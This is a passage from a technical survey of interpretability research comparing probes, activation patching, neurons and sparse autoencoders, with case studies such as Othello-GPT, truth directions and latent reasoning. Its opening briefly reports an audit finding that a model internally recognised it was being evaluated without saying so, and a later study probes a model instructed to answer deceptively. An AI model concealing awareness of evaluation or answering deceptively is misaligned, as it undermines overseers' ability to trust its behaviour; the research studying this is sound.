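Another method that needs no labels describes activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. The training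 rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the text to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) challenged the original reason for replacing neurons. It argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models are understandable without a second network. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence, including a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

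Earlier evidence that autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons had looked strong. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median autoencoder feature scored 12. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3 32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's value) have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on which activations are strong enough to count and what qualifies as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which someone could count as one job that grew or as several.

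Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied more systematic evidence from another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron, at least where its activations were strong. The simulation is the more convincing test, because even a vague description such as "about travel" would rule out most random text.

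Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. This seems to contradict the comparison of 100 features with 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M, but researchers use the word "neuron" differently. Brinkmann and colleagues use it for any coordinate of a hidden vector, while Tigges and colleagues mean only the units inside an MLP layer, so findings about one kind don't necessarily apply to the other.

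A neuron's effect can also be simpler than the list of inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

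Sceptics questioned how far Goodfire's results generalise. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test had also left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model needed 12 percent of its active neurons, rather than the 7.8 percent Goodfire reported.

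These measurements weaken the claim that a model's whole computation on a token is small enough to read. They don't test whether individual neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. They also don't rule out small circuits for particular behaviours, since most of the 286,000 neurons may have nothing to do with, for example, whether a verb is singular or plural.

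The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used and proposed tests on gibberish, attempts to evade safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Interpretability is most needed when a model behaves unexpectedly, and a description based on ordinary text may fail in those cases. testingthewaters also suggested checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

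Labelled data still gives probes an advantage, at least for detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and their effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

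## Studies that join a probe to an intervention

Probes are good detectors, but that doesn't explain why they turn up in so many mechanistic studies. If only an intervention can show that a model uses some information, a researcher who plans to intervene might as well skip the classifier. Yet 44 percent of the papers in the syntax review contain a probe, often alongside other methods. In a mechanistic study, the probe usually does at least one of four jobs:

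- checking cheaply whether a variable is present, and at which layers and positions
- naming what a component carries after patching has located it
- supplying the direction for an intervention
- telling apart algorithms that give the same answers

### Othello-GPT: reading a board and editing it

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer decoder model on records of games, in which each token named only the square just played. The training data included neither the rules nor the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal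 only 0.01 percent of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the model wasn't simply repeating memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on 1.7 percent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25 percent on the untrained network.

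To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activation x at the latest move until the probe reported the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L is the mismatch between the probe's reading and the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers can recompute the old value from unedited activations. In one of their examples, the edited disc returned to its original colour in the next layer.

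If the edited board has N legal moves, the model's N highest-ranked moves should match them. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. On 1,000 further boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Ordinary activation patching couldn't have been used for this last test, because it copies activations from a second game and no legal game leads to those boards. The probe made the edit possible by showing how to change the activations so that they represented a square as, for example, black.

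Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model with different labels. They classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player, instead of black or white:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
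| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd-numbered move or "yours" on an even-numbered one. No linear probe can separate this pattern of opposite corners, which the section on probing describes. About 53 percent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76 percent. The linear probe for black and white had apparently learned almost nothing about colour.

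With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's board state simply by adding the probe's direction at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they emptied a square. They also compared the "empty" direction with the output of the first layer's attention heads after a move. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, which let the researchers trace the model's representation of empty squares to specific heads. They present the change of labels as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white had seemed the obvious choice.

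Nanda and colleagues also compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which vocabulary projection gave all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, which the edits had not revealed. This became more common towards the end, and it also happened when the researchers required only 90 percent of the board to be right. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so the model could be using a shortcut. But editing the model's board representation in the second half of games still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the representation clearly affects the moves there too, although it is probably not their only source.

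In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The models learned similar board features, which the researchers could match to the real board with up to 99 percent accuracy without labelled examples. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be specific to one small network, though similar encodings don't prove that every model uses them in the same way.

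### Truth directions in Llama 2

Unlike Li and colleagues, who started with a probe, Marks and Tegmark (2023) started with activation patching in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave Llama 2 models two labelled examples and then a false statement to judge: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

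Patching had an effect at three groups of locations. The activations at the city's name probably represented the city. Those at the end of the prompt already contained the answer, since vocabulary projection turned them into words like "true". The third group was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark suspected that these activations represented whether the statement was true, but patching couldn't confirm this because Chicago and Toronto differ in many ways, and the patch transferred all of those differences.

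They therefore trained probes on activations at the full stop of simple statements about cities and numbers, and also tested them on other statements, such as ones about the meanings of Spanish words. The model might, however, have represented how probable the text was rather than whether it was true. For plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Negation reverses the correlation, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation was −0.89.

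To test whether truth probes detect only how probable a text is, Marks and Tegmark trained some probes only to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where truth and probability conflict. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" were over 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish words. The activations therefore contain something closer to truth than to probability, though it could be another closely related property, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

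They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe output as the average for true statements. They then ran the model on new statements about Spanish words, adding the direction to the activations that patching had identified or subtracting it from them. Effects are on the same scale as recovery from a patch, so 1 means that the model gave the opposite label as confidently as it did for statements where that label was correct.

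| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
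| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two types of truth probe had very similar accuracy on these statements, but in the 13B model the difference-in-means direction from the city data had roughly five times the effect of the logistic regression direction. Marks and Tegmark argue that when another feature overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction because doing so separates the classes more cleanly. They also prove that for normally distributed data, logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis, which barely outperformed random directions in CausalGym. But the gap is much smaller in the 70B model, and an ordinary linear probe slightly outperformed difference-in-means in CausalGym. The better choice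 therefore depends on the model and the data.

In the last row of the table, a direction learned from text that states no facts moved the 13B model's judgement most of the way from false to true, which casts some doubt on the name "truth". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. An intervention tested only on such statements can't distinguish the two properties. The main evidence for the name comes from the probes, which the researchers tested on statements where truth and probability conflict.

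Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model trained to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, keeping track of truth helps predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property, and it developed a linear separation between true and false.

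### Which algorithm tracks a rearrangement?

Even a complete list of a model's variables may be consistent with several algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task where this problem is easy to see. The input is a sequence of up to 100 permutations, each of which rearranges three or five objects, and the model must give the resulting order after each permutation. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, some from scratch and some pretrained on ordinary text.

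Every permutation is equivalent to a series of swaps between two objects, and its parity is odd or even according to the number of swaps. A model can find the parity of the final order just by counting the odd permutations in the input. Three objects have six possible orders, and knowing the parity narrows them to three.

Before looking inside the models, the researchers worked out what four possible algorithms should look like under probing and patching:

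| Algorithm | How it combines permutations | Probe for the order | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more in each layer | improves in equal steps | the same, or no improvement |
| Parallel | all together, in a fixed number of layers | perfect after those layers | perfect after those layers |
| Associative | in groups that double in length with each layer | accuracy doubles with each layer | the same, or no improvement |
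| Parity-associative | parity in a few early layers, the rest in doubling groups | accuracy rises exponentially | perfect after a few layers |

The patching experiment changes only the first permutation. At a chosen layer, it then restores the clean activations for a prefix, meaning all positions from the start up to some point. The length of prefix needed to restore the original answer reveals how far information about the first permutation has travelled. Under the associative algorithm, with a sequence of eight permutations a to h, the groups containing the first one would be:

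- after layer 1: ab, so the prefix must cover 2 positions
- after layer 2: abcd, so it must cover 4
- after layer 3: abcdefgh, so it must cover all 8

If the prefix doubles at each layer, seven layers are enough for 100 permutations, because 2⁷ = 128. The sequential algorithm would lengthen the prefix by one position per layer and need about 100 layers. In the parity-associative case, a doubling prefix should restore only about half the effect once the model has computed parity, because the parity part of the answer still comes from the altered sequence.

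Every model the researchers examined in this way matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and none matched the other two. For each model, the probing and patching results matched the same pattern. Two models could match different patterns even when only the order of their training data differed.

Further tests supported the distinction between associative and parity-associative models. In parity-associative models, restoring a medium-length prefix led to answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. In one such model for three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, the value expected if only parity is available. These models also had attention heads that favoured odd permutations. The strongest did so at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative models did so at more than 6 percent.

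In some associative models, a linear probe couldn't find the parity at any layer, even though the models gave the right order, which determines the parity. Without the patching results, this failure would have been hard to interpret.

Which algorithm a model learned depended more on its architecture and prior training than on its size. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they started from scratch. These proportions are less certain than the individual cases because the researchers classified models by their accuracy at different sequence lengths early in training instead of repeating all the probing and patching. Associative models generally performed better on longer sequences.

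Li, Guo and Andreas describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient. A different algorithm could produce the same patterns, so the study is stronger evidence against the sequential and parallel algorithms than for the exact details of the other two.

### Reasoning steps that never become words

Many models reason by writing out intermediate steps. In latent chain-of-thought, a model instead produces a few vectors that it never converts into text. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a training method called CODI, which compresses written steps into six such "thoughts". They used a three-layer model and a task with known intermediate values:

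s₁ = x₁

s₂ = s₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer s₃ is 21. A model that works step by step should compute s₂ before s₃.

A linear probe recovered s₂ at the marker before the first thought and at all six thoughts with close to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 2 percent for guessing. It couldn't recover x₃ from the thoughts, but it could at the position where the model gives its answer. This suggests that the model computes s₂ in the thoughts and combines it with x₃ only at the end.

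Patching confirmed the separate route for x₃. After the researchers altered x₃, restoring clean activations at the thoughts never restored the correct answer, but restoring them at the answer position in the later layers always did. When they altered x₂, a patch at the marker could restore the answer completely. Patches at the first and second thoughts restored it in about 80 and 70 percent of cases, and patches at later thoughts had no effect.

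Liang and Pan then swapped activations between pairs of prompts that had the same x₃ but different values of s₂. In another experiment, they blocked the answer position's attention to all but one of the markers and thoughts at a time.

| Position | Swaps that produced the other prompt's answer | Accuracy with only this position available |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the thoughts | 90.1% | 4.9% |
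| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

All six thoughts look equally important in the probe results, but swapping the last two hardly ever changed the answer. Liang and Pan conclude that the early positions drive the computation and that the later ones are no longer the main route to the answer.

In the blocking experiment, accuracy was still 80 percent with only thought 4 available, although restoring a clean activation there had no effect. The two results are compatible if several thoughts contain copies of s₂. A change at the marker can spread to every later position, but a change at thought 4 leaves the earlier copies unchanged, and these are still available to the answer position. The late copies therefore seem to be usable but largely redundant, and "decodable but unused" is too strong a description of them.

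On longer problems, the model didn't work through every step. When four or more steps followed the first value, the probes could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate values. This shortcut is possible because multiplying by 10 mod 50, for example, reduces 50 possible values to 5 and so discards most information about the earlier steps. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge values in this way. No multiplier loses information when the modulus is prime. With prime moduli such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply, and the probes could no longer decode even the last intermediate value from the thoughts.

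The study also illustrates how much less computation probing takes than patching. Liang and Pan trained 896 probes for seven inputs, but all the probes could use activations saved from a single run per example. Patching the same locations takes 64 runs for each altered example, so altering each of the seven inputs in turn on 5,000 examples would take about 2.2 million runs. Gradient approximations reduce this number, but using a probe to decide where to patch still takes little computation.

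Probes can also help diagnose mistakes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9 percent of these cases, so in most of them the information had reached that layer but the model failed to select it. Patching between a successful and a failed run could show where a change corrects the answer, but not whether the failed run already contained it.

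### Naming a signal without a probe

Some studies identify a signal without training a classifier, which suggests that the probing step can be skipped. In the Gemma agreement study, a principal component was enough to identify the signal. Vocabulary projection also revealed s₂ in the latent thoughts, because the intermediate values are numbers that the model can output.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) identified a signal that isn't a word. They gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. For example, the first story might mention beer and then coffee, with "coffee" as the right answer. A second story has the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, and its answer, "tea", is the drink mentioned first. They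 copied the activation at the final colon from the second story into the first.

After layer 56, the patch changed the answer to "tea", so the activation contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both questions. The activation must have carried something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. The researchers also learned a mask to isolate the relevant part of the activation, but patching the whole vector had the same effect.

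This is better evidence than a probe could provide, because one experiment both identifies the signal and shows that the model uses it. But the design requires a hypothesis that predicts a third answer. Subject-verb agreement has no third answer, so the same design couldn't distinguish a signal for the subject's number from a signal for a verb the model has already chosen. Each new hypothesis also needs its own pairs of stories, whereas a researcher can probe for dozens of labels in one set of saved activations. A researcher who has a precise hypothesis and a task that can test it therefore doesn't need a probe. Probing is more useful earlier, when there are many possible variables and locations to consider.

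### Probing first or patching first

Researchers who probe first, as in the studies of Othello-GPT and latent reasoning, can search widely before spending time on interventions. But they may mistake what the probe reads best for what the model relies on.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this error in a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each, as estimated from its gradients. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked highly in both changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked highly only by alignment with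 the probe changed 6 percent, and ablating random features changed 1 percent.

Part of that gap arises because the probe-only group excluded the features with the largest estimated effects. The gap also narrowed to 12 versus 9 percent when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Another comparison avoids the exclusion problem. The 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6.1 percent of answers, while 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score, which also depends on how active they are, changed 17.6 percent. A probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter, even when the probe as a whole points in a useful direction.

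Patching first, as Marks and Tegmark did, restricts the search to activations that are known to affect the output. But even if patching a location changes the answer and a probe there can read truth, truth may not have caused the change. The probe may be reading a different part of the vector from the one that changed the answer, like the unused coordinate in the two-coordinate model. At the locations that patching had selected in the 13B model, the logistic regression direction from the city data had good accuracy, but intervening along it had an effect of only 0.13, which neither the patching nor the accuracy had revealed.

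A search that begins with patching also depends on the prompts used to choose the location. In the 70B model, the effect at the full stop appeared for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words. And patching can miss places where information is still accumulating. In the image models in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a special position gathers information for the final answer. This position encoded the object count fairly accurately before the final layers, but swapping its activation changed the prediction only in those layers, possibly because attention was still adding information to it. Probing only where patching worked would have missed the earlier stages of the count.

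## Following probes and interventions through training

Researchers usually probe and patch a model after its training has ended. Some repeat both experiments on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way, to find out whether a property becomes readable before the model uses it. For the sentences about the author and the senators, the design would be:

1. Choose checkpoints that run from the untrained model to the finished one.
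2. At each checkpoint, train a probe for the subject's number at "senators" and test it on new nouns.
3. At the same layer and position, swap the activation's value along the probe's direction and measure the change in the logit difference.
4. Record how often the checkpoint prefers the right verb without any intervention.
5. Compare the points at which each measure first rises above its baseline.

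Pythia is a common choice because each model comes with 154 checkpoints, as Dahiya and Blondin note in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026).

If researchers test only the finished model, a failed swap may just mean that the probe's direction is a poor one for intervening. Suppose the probe succeeds at both step 1,000 and step 10,000, but the swap succeeds only at step 10,000. The later success shows that the swap can detect when this model uses the probed information, which makes the earlier failure more informative. The architecture and test sentences are the same at both steps, so any change must come from what the model learned in between.

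### How an effect spreads through a sentence

Arora and colleagues followed two of CausalGym's tasks through the training of Pythia-1B, learning new DAS directions at every checkpoint. One task concerns negative polarity items, words such as "any" that usually need a negation earlier in the sentence:

- **No** athlete that loved the ministers has landed → **any**
- **The** athlete that loved the ministers has landed → **some**

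In the finished model, the information about negation passes through "that" in early layers and "has" in middle layers before it reaches "landed", where the model predicts the next word. This route developed in steps:

| Training step | Where a swap changed the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | the first word (in all layers but the last) and "landed" |
| 2,000 | also "has" in the middle layers, with the first word now important only in early layers |
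| 3,000 | also "that" |

The other task concerns filler-gap dependencies, in which a word like "who" stands in for a phrase that is missing later in the sentence:

- My friend reported **that** the uncle forged the painting with the help of → **him**
- My friend reported **who** the uncle forged the painting with the help of → **.**

At step 2,000, swaps had an effect at "that" or "who", at the "the" that follows, and at the final "of". Swaps at the main verb of the clause, "forged", began to have an effect after step 10,000. In both tasks, the model first learned to move the information directly to the last position and later learned to route it through intermediate positions.

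Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns these mechanisms in discrete stages. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found more gradual learning in a model the size of GPT-2 small, trained on up to 100 million tokens of the kind of text children might encounter. They also learned new DAS directions at each of 19 checkpoints. For questions such as "Who did the teacher like", the largest effect on CausalGym's scale grew from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. The two results are compatible, since a new position can join the route suddenly while the overall effect grows steadily.

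In Pythia-1B, DAS also found an effect at initialisation, when the model could not have learned any grammar, so an effect at step 1,000 is evidence of a learned mechanism only to the extent that it exceeds the effect at step 0. The probe's directions, which don't depend on the model's output, identified largely the same important positions as DAS, so the later sequence is more trustworthy than the earliest measurements. Because swapping along a probe's direction is still an intervention, these trajectories show when the model began to use the information, but not when a probe could first read it.

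### A lag in six Pythia models

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured both. The study covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. It has four families of tasks: a plain contrast between answers, the same with distracting cues, answers that go against the model's expectations, and interference from related but wrong patterns. For each combination of model, checkpoint and task, Xun took three measurements:

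- how well a linear probe could read the right answer from the residual stream
- how well the model's own output scores identified the right answer
- how much the output changed when Xun added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation

The first two use a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the third, Xun compared the effect e with the effects of random directions of the same length at the same place:

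z = (e − average effect of random directions) / (standard deviation of those effects)

The probe scored at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The other measures behaved very differently:

| Model | Output, step 1,000 | Output, step 8,000 | Output, step 143,000 | Steering z, step 1,000 | Steering z, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.711 | −1.81 | +0.97 |
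| 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.968 | −2.68 | −0.56 |
| 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.896 | −1.88 | +0.45 |
| 12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.909 | −0.12 | −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 pairings of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2, so steering's effect was not significantly different from that of random directions. Four pairings, all from the first 2,000 steps, had a significant effect in the wrong direction. The only significant positive effect was in the 12B model at step 8,000, and it had vanished by step 16,000. By chance alone, about one pairing in 48 would have a z above 2.

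Xun fixed the analysis plan in advance and reports that stronger edits had no greater effect. Before using each checkpoint, Xun verified that its weights differed from those of the others, and found a public copy of Pythia-2.8B in which files labelled with different training steps contained identical weights. This error would have made the model appear not to change during training. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction but counted as "weak" under the study's own rules.

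The study does not establish how long the lag is, because a lasting causal effect never appeared. The probe worked by step 1,000, but steering still failed at the end of training. Xun describes the order as "read-before-write" in 11 out of 11 cases, but these are 11 of 192 units, selected because their milestones came in the expected order. The two planned tests of when control emerges, one across model sizes and one over time, were inconclusive.

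Xun also argues that later layers increasingly ignore the encoding. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, and the effect of steering at the end was 0.108 percent of the final size, or about 0.002. The study's noise level for this model is 0.033, so the effect was indistinguishable from zero, and dividing it by a growing number doesn't show that the model's reliance on the encoding fell.

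The output scores are better evidence of a lag than the steering results. In the 2.8B model, they stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 through step 4,000, although the probe could already decode the answer almost perfectly. The information was available for thousands of steps before it had much effect on the model's choice. By the end of training, the output scores had reached 0.968, so the model must have been using information about the answer. Steering along the probe's direction still had no effect, which suggests that it missed the encoding the model used. So the lack of a steering effect at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the model was not using the information.

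### Probes through training, causal tracing afterwards

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on invented facts about 1,000 entities. In one task, the model had to choose which of several entities had the highest or lowest value for an attribute such as height. Some models gave only the answer, while others first wrote out each entity's value. All models saw every individual fact, but the training comparisons involved only 90 percent of the entities, and the tests used the rest. In one setting with three entities, models that wrote out the values reached half of their final accuracy after about 16,000 steps, compared with 120,000 for models that gave only the answer.

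The researchers fitted probes for the answer at every layer throughout the models' training. In the answer-only models, the probes failed in early layers, improved through the middle layers and did best near the output. In the models that wrote out values, the probes did well at every layer.

For causal tracing, the researchers changed a word in the query, copied one activation from that run into the normal run, and measured

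effect = log p(answer, normal run) − log p(answer, patched run)

The study doesn't report this effect across checkpoints, so it can't show whether the information became readable before the models began using it. In the answer-only models, patches mattered most in layers 1 to 7 and had less effect in the later layers, where the probes did best. This mismatch probably arose because the two methods examined different positions. The probes read the last token of the query, while the tracing results cover the tokens for the attribute and the entities. Once attention has carried the information to the end, changing it at an entity's token has little effect. In the models that wrote out values, tracing found no clear pattern for comparing or sorting, but strong effects in the middle and upper layers when the task was to follow a chain of relations.

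Pengmei and colleagues report that partway through training, models often gave the right answer after incorrect written steps, and that the steps and answers became consistent later. The researchers attribute this lag to shortcuts that bypass the written steps. But a guess among three entities is right a third of the time, and a slightly wrong value can still leave the right entity ranked first. Some of the mismatch would therefore appear even if the model always relied on what it had written.

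### Other explanations for a lag

When a probe succeeds earlier in training than an intervention, the model may have encoded something it doesn't yet use, or the intervention may be too weak. In CausalGym, swapping along a probe's direction in the fully trained Pythia-6.9B multiplied the odds of the other answer by about 31. The largest effect of Xun's standard edit in any model was 0.016 logits, which changes the odds by less than 2 percent. The tasks differ, but so do the interventions: a swap moves the activation along the probe's direction by the full difference between two real inputs, whereas Xun's standard edit adds a vector of length 1. In the 12B model, that length was about 26 times the activation's typical size along the probe's direction at the start of training and less than half of it at the end. The early edits may have pushed activations far outside their normal range, which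 could explain why some of them backfired. Xun's flat results at other strengths are evidence against the edits being merely too small, although each edit acted at only one place in the network.

The direction may also move during training. Xun thought no one had measured steering through training, but She, Li and colleagues (2025) had done so a year earlier in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, using the 7-billion-parameter model CrystalCoder. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue, extracted a direction for an emotion from pairs of short scenarios, and added it to the model's activations. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the replies expressed the emotion. Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68 percent of the way through training, although the model could express anger earlier when prompted.

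The direction for anger changed abruptly around the time steering began to work, and it matched the model's activations well only from then on. Earlier steering may therefore have failed because the direction was poorly estimated, rather than because the model encoded anger but did not use it. Judged by how well the direction matched the activations, anger became readable and steerable at about the same time, despite the apparent lag.

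Learning a new direction at each checkpoint avoids using an outdated one, but then it is harder to tell whether the directions represent the same thing. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, address this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. Each feature has one shared value for a given token but a separate direction at each checkpoint:

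f = ReLU(Σ W_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = V_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, and the columns of V_c are the features' directions there. The researchers estimated how much removing each feature would affect subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 2, 68 and 30 percent after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Features like this one became more important while detectors for word fragments, such as the "ans" in "vans", faded. The estimates rely on gradients, and the shares don't measure the size of the effects, but the method can track a feature as its direction changes.

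A very sensitive probe can create a lag even when encoding and use begin together. Suppose that plural and singular activations lie at +s and −s along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each, and that the output multiplies this coordinate by w. Let s and w both grow steadily from 0 to 1 during training. After 30 percent of training, both are 0.3:

probe accuracy = Φ(0.3 / 0.1) = 99.9%

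effect of a swap = 2sw = 0.18, compared with 2 at the end

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the experiment can only detect effects of at least 0.5, the researcher will conclude that the model began using the property halfway through training, long after the probe became almost perfect, even though the model used it from the start.

The choice of checkpoints can also hide when an encoding begins. Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or by about step 2,000. Xun's first checkpoint, at step 1,000, falls in the middle of that rise. Because the probe was already near its maximum there, the study can't show when the answer became readable, or whether a probe could have read it from an untrained model. Ravfogel and colleagues found a clear onset in a one-layer model they trained,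 where true and false statements abruptly became linearly separable after about 7,500 batches, well after the model had memorised its training facts.

A model can also use the same information in opposite ways at different times. Dahiya and Blondin studied the two-name sentences from the section on activation patching, where the answer is "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose correctly between the two names only 31.7 percent of the time, because it preferred the repeated one. They then replaced the activations at the second "John" in several layers with those from a prompt that had a new name there:

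| Checkpoint | Logit difference before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
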